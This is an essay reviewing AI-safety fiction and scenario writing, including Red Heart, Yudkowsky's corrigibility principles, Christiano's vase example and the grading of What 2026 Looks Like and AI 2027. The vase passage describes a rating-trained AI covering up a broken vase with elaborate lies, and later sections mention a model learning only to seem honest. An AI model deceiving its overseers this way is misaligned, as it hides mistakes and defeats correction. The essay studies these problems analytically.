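Analysis, rather than fiction, exposed the flaws. The stories missed the mathematical one because Harms wrote Cora and Yunna from his intuitive notion of corrigibility, which the formula failed to match. A writer guided by that intuition would not have had Cora destroy the world because Prince sincerely asked for tea, but one who made her follow the formula to the letter might have. Harms still feels good about the novel, which is reasonable as far as the formula is concerned. The novel starts too late to help with the other two flaws, which concern how to get a corrigible AI in the first place.

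### Why Harms thinks fiction persuades

Harms makes larger claims for fiction as communication in an essay about the power of stories to change minds, which he posted the day *Red Heart* came out. He begins with Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames* in 1983, worried that a hacker could get into a military computer, and ordered a security review. The review found that the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought. Harms admits that anecdotes like this may be coincidences, so he adds five reasons to expect fiction to persuade.

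Because of the conjunction fallacy, detail makes a story feel true. Harms suspects that people treat detail as a sign that the speaker has dealt with the real world. Fiction also makes readers less defensive, because they don't treat a character's opinions as an attack they have to answer. Harms could write several kinds of Chinese communist for *Red Heart* without stopping to refute them. People who would never finish a technical paper will read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend. A novelist can also stipulate facts that are disputed in reality, such as whether some current AI models are power-hungry or only playing a role, and explore what follows. And most people respond more to what is exciting or funny than to statistics.

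Harms then concedes that all of these, "with the possible exception of decreased defensiveness", work for false ideas as well as true ones. He gives an embarrassing example of his own. He once confidently told someone at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, because he had read a novel in which that was true and had remembered it as a surprising fact. The exception looks doubtful, because a reader who isn't arguing with the author is also open to the author's mistakes.

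Harms's remedy is for writers to draw attention to their own uncertainty by getting readers to think about a question before the story answers it. He told 80,000 Hours that he hopes *Red Heart* leaves people thinking that arms races are dumb and corrigibility is exciting, but he cares more that they think deeply than which conclusion they reach. He worries that some readers will take the novel as a reason to race China.

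### How much readers' testimony proves

Several people in AI safety have told Harms that *Crystal Society* made them aware of the risks. One commented on his essay that the trilogy was the major reason for their concern. They said it had helped them grasp ideas such as the difference between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, which led them to Nick Bostrom's work.

The most famous case is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist. Harms names Neel Nanda and Alex Turner among the AI researchers who credit it with drawing them into the field. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, participants looked for questions that would divide them into equal groups, and the first that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?"

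This is good evidence that many people in that room had found the community through the book. It is weak evidence of how the book affects readers in general, because those who put it down and forgot about it weren't at the reunion and don't write to thank authors. Some who came might have found the community anyway, for instance through Yudkowsky's essays. Harms came through Yudkowsky's technical work. He doubts that the book did more for the community than the essays did, and he sees no obvious skew toward either when people tell him how they got involved.

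Experiments can deal with this bias by assigning people to a story or to a comparison group. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled such research in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. Exposure to a narrative correlated at 0.17 with beliefs that fitted it and at 0.19 with attitudes, or about 3% and 4% of the variation between people. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies. It remained unclear whether fictional stories differed from factual ones in their effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covers 25 studies and gives a much smaller overall correlation of 0.063, with no significant effect for printed stories. Groves and Green analysed 377 findings from 77 experiments on radio, television and film, so their work bears only indirectly on novels.

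It is less clear how long the effects last. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, a review by a novelist who writes variations on *Pride and Prejudice*, describes an experiment in which students' attitudes to food changed after they read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, but mostly reverted within a year. However, that book is non-fiction. Another meta-analysis found that narratives still had more effect than other messages on attitudes and behaviour when these were measured later, but not on beliefs.

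The same review covers surveys of people who read novels about climate change. Concerned readers became alarmed, while people who thought climate change was a hoax rarely read the books and didn't change their minds when they did. The reviewer expected AI researchers to be similarly resistant, because their daily experience was of AI being "extremely dumb". He was writing around the time of GPT-3, and that obstacle has largely disappeared since then.

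These experiments measure the average shift in a group, usually soon after one short exposure, whereas Harms hopes most that a few readers of a long novel will change careers. If one reader in ten thousand did so, an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss it, but it could still matter a great deal to a field as small as alignment. The small averages therefore don't refute the testimony, though they don't support the idea that a novel will shift public opinion very far either.

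AI models may also learn from stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, adding synthetic text that made up about 1% of the training data. Text about misbehaving AIs, some of it science fiction, raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, while similar text about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same documents in a later stage of training for a model similar to o4-mini. The differences mostly disappeared after reasoning training and in more realistic tests.

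### Small ideas instead of messages

A writer who worries about persuading people of something false can try to persuade them of less. *AI Fables*, a post by another fiction writer interested in AI risk, starts from someone else's list of messages to spread, such as that alignment research is great. The writer is "allergic to propaganda" and isn't sure the messages are right. He would rather convey small ideas that readers can use to reach their own conclusions, such as that AIs with very different goals may all seek power. He suggests short fables that people could tell around a fire. People can already learn from tales of djinni and golems that getting exactly what they asked for can be a disaster. He would like a fable about a less familiar danger, that training gives an AI a different goal from the one its makers intended.

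A fable with one idea gives readers less to absorb without noticing than a novel like *Red Heart* does, and its lesson is easier to see. But even a simple fable depends on assumptions. Yudkowsky commented that writers should now avoid stories in which a genie does what you asked but not what you wanted. He had written such stories himself when it seemed possible that humans would control what an AI wanted. He argued that with deep learning, nobody knows how to give a superintelligence a particular wish at all, so the fable trains people to think about a situation they can't get into. Another commenter answered that we might still learn how, and then the wording of the wish would matter.

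Yudkowsky's complaint also applies to *Red Heart*. Its characters have to worry about who will command a corrigible AI, a problem that arises only after someone has managed to build one.

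## Stories written to be criticised: a list of safety principles and the AI vignettes

The reviewers found gaps in *Red Heart* after it was finished, so Harms could no longer fill them. In June 2022, Yudkowsky asked other researchers to compete with a piece of his fiction before he published it. He had recently posted a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and the top-rated comment claimed that many other people could have written it. When readers asked why he had never challenged anyone to try, he posted *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He doubted that such contests persuade anybody, but he gave other writers about a day to write a better list of principles for a corrigible AI than the one he was working on.

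Yudkowsky's own list was an instalment, or "tag", of an online novel he co-wrote about a visitor from a planet called dath ilan who lands in a fantasy country run by Hell. Researchers on dath ilan have worked out how they would build a limited AI in a hurry if they ever had to. He wrote the instalment, about 2,200 words, in one afternoon.

### Brooms, bananas and off-switches

The instalment lists about fifteen principles, and several use the example of an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. One principle is that the task must have limits. The broom's owner should specify how long the cauldron has to stay full, and that a 99.9% chance of its being full is as good as a 99.99% chance. Otherwise the broom keeps fetching water and floods the workshop. A related principle is that every part of the AI should look for an adequate solution, never the best one, because extreme solutions tend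 to push other things to extremes and break them. For example, the AI shouldn't engineer a special banana if an ordinary one will do.

The AI should also have few side effects. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that tried to make its impact as small as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway. Another principle requires an off-switch in everything the AI makes or plans, because a broom with a switch could still animate other brooms without one. The last idea on the list is an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to work out the principles its makers forgot. Dath ilan's researchers think this is too difficult to attempt in a hurry.

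The fictional setting let Yudkowsky skip a hard problem. On dath ilan, it is trivial to design an AI that lets people press its off-switch and doesn't try to make them press it. On Earth, MIRI researchers and their co-authors had published a paper on this problem in 2015 but had only a partial solution. Yudkowsky stipulated that dath ilan had solved it, as Uckelman says fiction writers may, so he could go straight to the switches on the other brooms. But dath ilan has never built the machine, so the instalment has no storm or quarrelling engineers to test a principle, and its example of the cancer patient would work just as well in an essay.

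### Christiano's vase and Kulveit's forty minutes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied that a list of principles was at the wrong level of abstraction. He wanted to know which features of an AI's training or operation would make it corrigible, and he didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of items like "shuts down when asked". He also guessed that people would judge the competing lists largely by taste.

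Christiano explained his alternative with an example. Someone is cleaning your house and breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner could tell you, or sweep up the pieces and say nothing, or hide the evidence clumsily and deny everything, or buy an identical vase and support the deception with elaborate lies. Suppose you rate the cleaner's work out of ten. You might give 8 for the confession, 5 for the silent sweeping and 1 for the clumsy cover-up, but 10 for the perfect replacement, because you think nothing happened. (The numbers are invented, but the order is Christiano's.)

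An AI trained to earn high ratings could therefore end up at either end of this range. Christiano calls behaviour near the confession corrigible and behaviour near the perfect deception incorrigible. Behaviour in between gets bad ratings because people who notice that they are losing information or control try to get it back. Christiano thinks this makes corrigibility a fairly sharp category, and that anyone who wants to train it needs to understand the difference between the two ends.

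One reader asked whether the ends would still be separate if behaviour could vary in many ways at once, rather than along a single line. Christiano said he couldn't define a space of behaviours in which they were, and that if he could, the problem would probably be solved. Another commenter described Yudkowsky's principles as ways for a designer to make the bad end harder to reach. Elaborate deceptions usually require many changes to the world, so an AI that avoided side effects would have a reason not to buy a vase.

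Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen principles in about forty minutes. He suggested hidden tripwires, parts of the environment that the AI loses reward for disturbing but can't identify in advance. He also suggested a small penalty for every step of reasoning, which would rise steeply as the AI thought more. His strangest proposal was an AI that ultimately wants to stop existing and finds that completing its task is the simplest way to do so. A reader objected that a powerful AI with this wish might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild it. Another reader defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who hopes to become unnecessary but doesn't quit on the first day.

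That short exchange tested a principle more severely than anything in the instalment did. So did another entry, whose author noticed that two natural principles conflict. An AI that must avoid affecting anything outside a small region has to think about what lies outside it, which a second principle would forbid. Lauro Langosco wrote his list before reading any of the others, but he too wanted an AI that settles for a 99% chance of success and simulates other minds no more than the task requires. Many of these ideas were evidently in circulation already, and Langosco said most of his weren't original.

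One reply called Kulveit's list the best so far. A reader who later compared it with Yudkowsky's attributed most of the difference to taste, as Christiano had predicted. That reader found Yudkowsky's list less arbitrary after talking to him, which suggests that the story left out some of his reasoning.

### What later researchers took from the list

In 2023 Christopher King reposted the instalment on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, with a heading for each principle and a summary at the end. He said it seemed to come from some sort of role-playing server. Someone else spent about three hours expanding Kulveit's comment into a separate post.

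In his 2024 survey of writing on corrigibility, Harms went through Yudkowsky's principles one at a time. He adopted the principle that the AI should think in concepts its operators can easily describe, and was embarrassed to have left it out of his own list. He strongly rejected the principle that the AI shouldn't model other minds. An AI has to understand something about its principal's mind to tell the order "shut down" from the sentence "when I say 'shut down', you need to turn off".

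The novel also influenced Harms more directly. After reading the 2015 paper, he thought corrigibility was hard and perhaps impossible. Reading the novel in 2023 got him thinking about it again, and this, together with conversations with colleagues, led him toward CAST. The last idea on the list especially inspired him, and he proposes to attempt it, though dath ilan's researchers wouldn't.

This is the clearest case so far of fiction changing a research programme, but it did so by communicating. An older page on Arbital, generally attributed to Yudkowsky, had already described the same idea as the "hard problem of corrigibility". Other principles may have been new, since Yudkowsky said that he had written up only some of them more seriously before. The novel gave him a reason to write the rest down, but it seems to have contributed nothing else to them, since King could cut the plot without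 losing any of the argument. The public challenge brought in the rival lists, Christiano's vase and the objections to particular principles, and it could have done the same for an ordinary blog post.

### Futures written one year at a time

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, made criticism part of the writing in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The project's first purpose was to check that abstract views about the future have plausible concrete instances. People may believe that AI will cause human extinction, or that a certain plan would prevent it, without being able to describe one believable course of events leading to that outcome. If every attempt contains a step that nobody can make believable, they have some reason to doubt the view, although the writers may just lack imagination. The group also hoped to notice recurring themes and to collect enough different futures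 that no single one would bias people's thinking. That last aim partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about *The Matrix*.

The procedure was to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the criticism died down. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) announced a two-day online event he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. He gave examples of useful criticism, such as asking whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point. Participants didn't need literary talent, and they could come just to criticise. Ngo's friend with the fifty "like what?" comments played a similar role, though for a different purpose. The procedure's obvious weakness is that critics who share the writer's assumptions will run out of objections too early.

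Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for this workshop and posted it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had all happened and wrote the history of 2023, and so on. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to entertain anyone or prove a point. He had to make up a lot, and found it painfully obvious how little he knew. When a development seemed implausible, he sometimes kept it because he couldn't think of a better one.

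His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2029, but by using this method he ended up, without planning to, with AI already taking over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he published the story only up to 2026.

### How 2026 turned out

An independent assessment on LessWrong, *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct claims, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 claims for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent only about an hour scoring the claims and relied mostly on intuition.

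Kokotajlo went through the whole story with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had described models that write "notes to self" before they answer, which researchers now call chain of thought. He had also described "bureaucracies" of models that call on each other and check each other's work, much like today's agent systems. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5×10²⁵ operations, which matched the research group Epoch AI's central estimate in mid-2024. He expected revenue to cover the cost of training by about 2023, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

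Kokotajlo was wrong about much of the world around the models. In the story, AI propaganda surges, and by 2026 the internet has split into ideological territories, one of which has its own email and payment systems built by Mormons. He told Collier that his propaganda prediction was basically wrong, though he is unsure how much propaganda goes unnoticed. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they didn't.

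Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions came true in ways he hadn't foreseen. He expected AI to reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and developers to build assistants by training language models on games like it. A program called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, at least against people who didn't know it was an AI, but the assistants came from training on mathematics, coding and web research. Because his story included these details, readers can see that he predicted the right result for the wrong reason, which they couldn't have learned from a forecast that said only "assistants by 2026".

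Critics had pointed out the weak parts in 2021. The propaganda plot assumed that most Americans got their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit, and Grace objected that they didn't. Another reader thought the internet would take longer to split. Kokotajlo largely accepted both points but left the plot as it was. Two comments are a small sample, but they suggest that the workshop's procedure could expose errors years before events did.

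Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, explains why the technical claims did better. A forecaster can extend the trend line for computing power or capabilities and take the result seriously even when it sounds like science fiction, but there is no such trend line for what voters or governments will do.

It is less clear that telling a story helped Kokotajlo to forecast. A commenter on his post spent half an hour writing predictions without a story. The commenter correctly predicted that AI models would be good enough to pass the multistate bar exam in 2023 and that Elon Musk would return to building AI that year, but also made some bad misses, such as predicting that models would score only about 40% on a well-known mathematics test in 2024. Kokotajlo's vignette was also one of several from the workshops, and people naturally remember the one that did well.

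Kokotajlo himself makes a different claim for the method, that it led him to a specific research question. He told Collier that he hadn't thought about what chatbots will say when users ask whether they have feelings, or how companies will shape the answers, until he reached that point in the story. In the story, companies first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and then competition leads to more interesting answers. He considers this partly right, though he now thinks he gave too much weight to market forces. Ngo and Harms have described nothing as clear as this example of writing leading to a research question.

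### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) applied the same method as a team in *AI 2027*. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also used trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts, published research supplements, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one that begins from roughly the same point but in which development slows down.

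The scenario reached far more people than a forum post usually does. 80,000 Hours made a video of it, and the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. Many readers asked why they should trust a science fiction story, and Collier had felt the same about parts of it. The title also misled people, because the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year but their median estimates were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025. As Yudkowsky had complained, a story can't show a spread of estimates.

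Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, and they had predicted $18 billion. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the company in the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress on the measurable claims was about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%.

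In the scenario, 2027 begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the events set in 2027 would start around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so in February they moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

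Their own forecasts have since moved back towards the story. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates slightly in August. Most other forecasters had instead underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, and that those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies.

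*AI 2027* has also been less accurate about politics than about technology. Nardo points out that in the scenario China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, whereas in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

### Where a vignette stops being fiction

A sentence in a vignette stops being fiction when its author offers it as a best guess about the real world and it is definite enough for events to contradict it. Anyone can check the story's coding score for mid-2025 against the real one, unlike the events in OpenBrain's offices.

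Authors don't always make clear which sentences are predictions. Kokotajlo says he never meant that every detail of his 2021 story would come true, which is reasonable, but the same defence would let an author take credit for correct details and dismiss wrong ones as colour. The LessWrong evaluator had to decide what counted as a prediction, and included "the hype is building". Scoring numerical predictions also involves choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 of them, seven about computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75% of the expected pace, but they preferred to average over categories, which gives about 65%. They also scored the speed-up that AI gives to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start. One of them had to explain this to a critic at Second Thoughts.

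A novel doesn't lead to these disputes. Harms doesn't claim that the premise of *Red Heart* is realistic, so nothing the Chinese government does can count against it. A reader who finds a character's decision implausible has found a fault in the book, but when a workshop participant finds a government's decision in a vignette implausible, the author has to defend it as something that could happen in the real world, or change it and rewrite every year that follows.

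Dates are least useful for checking alignment researchers' most important claims, such as whether a model is aligned. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wonders whether its model is honest or has only learned to be honest about things people can check. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes wrong. Until then, checking such claims depends on critics like those who answered Yudkowsky and Kulveit.
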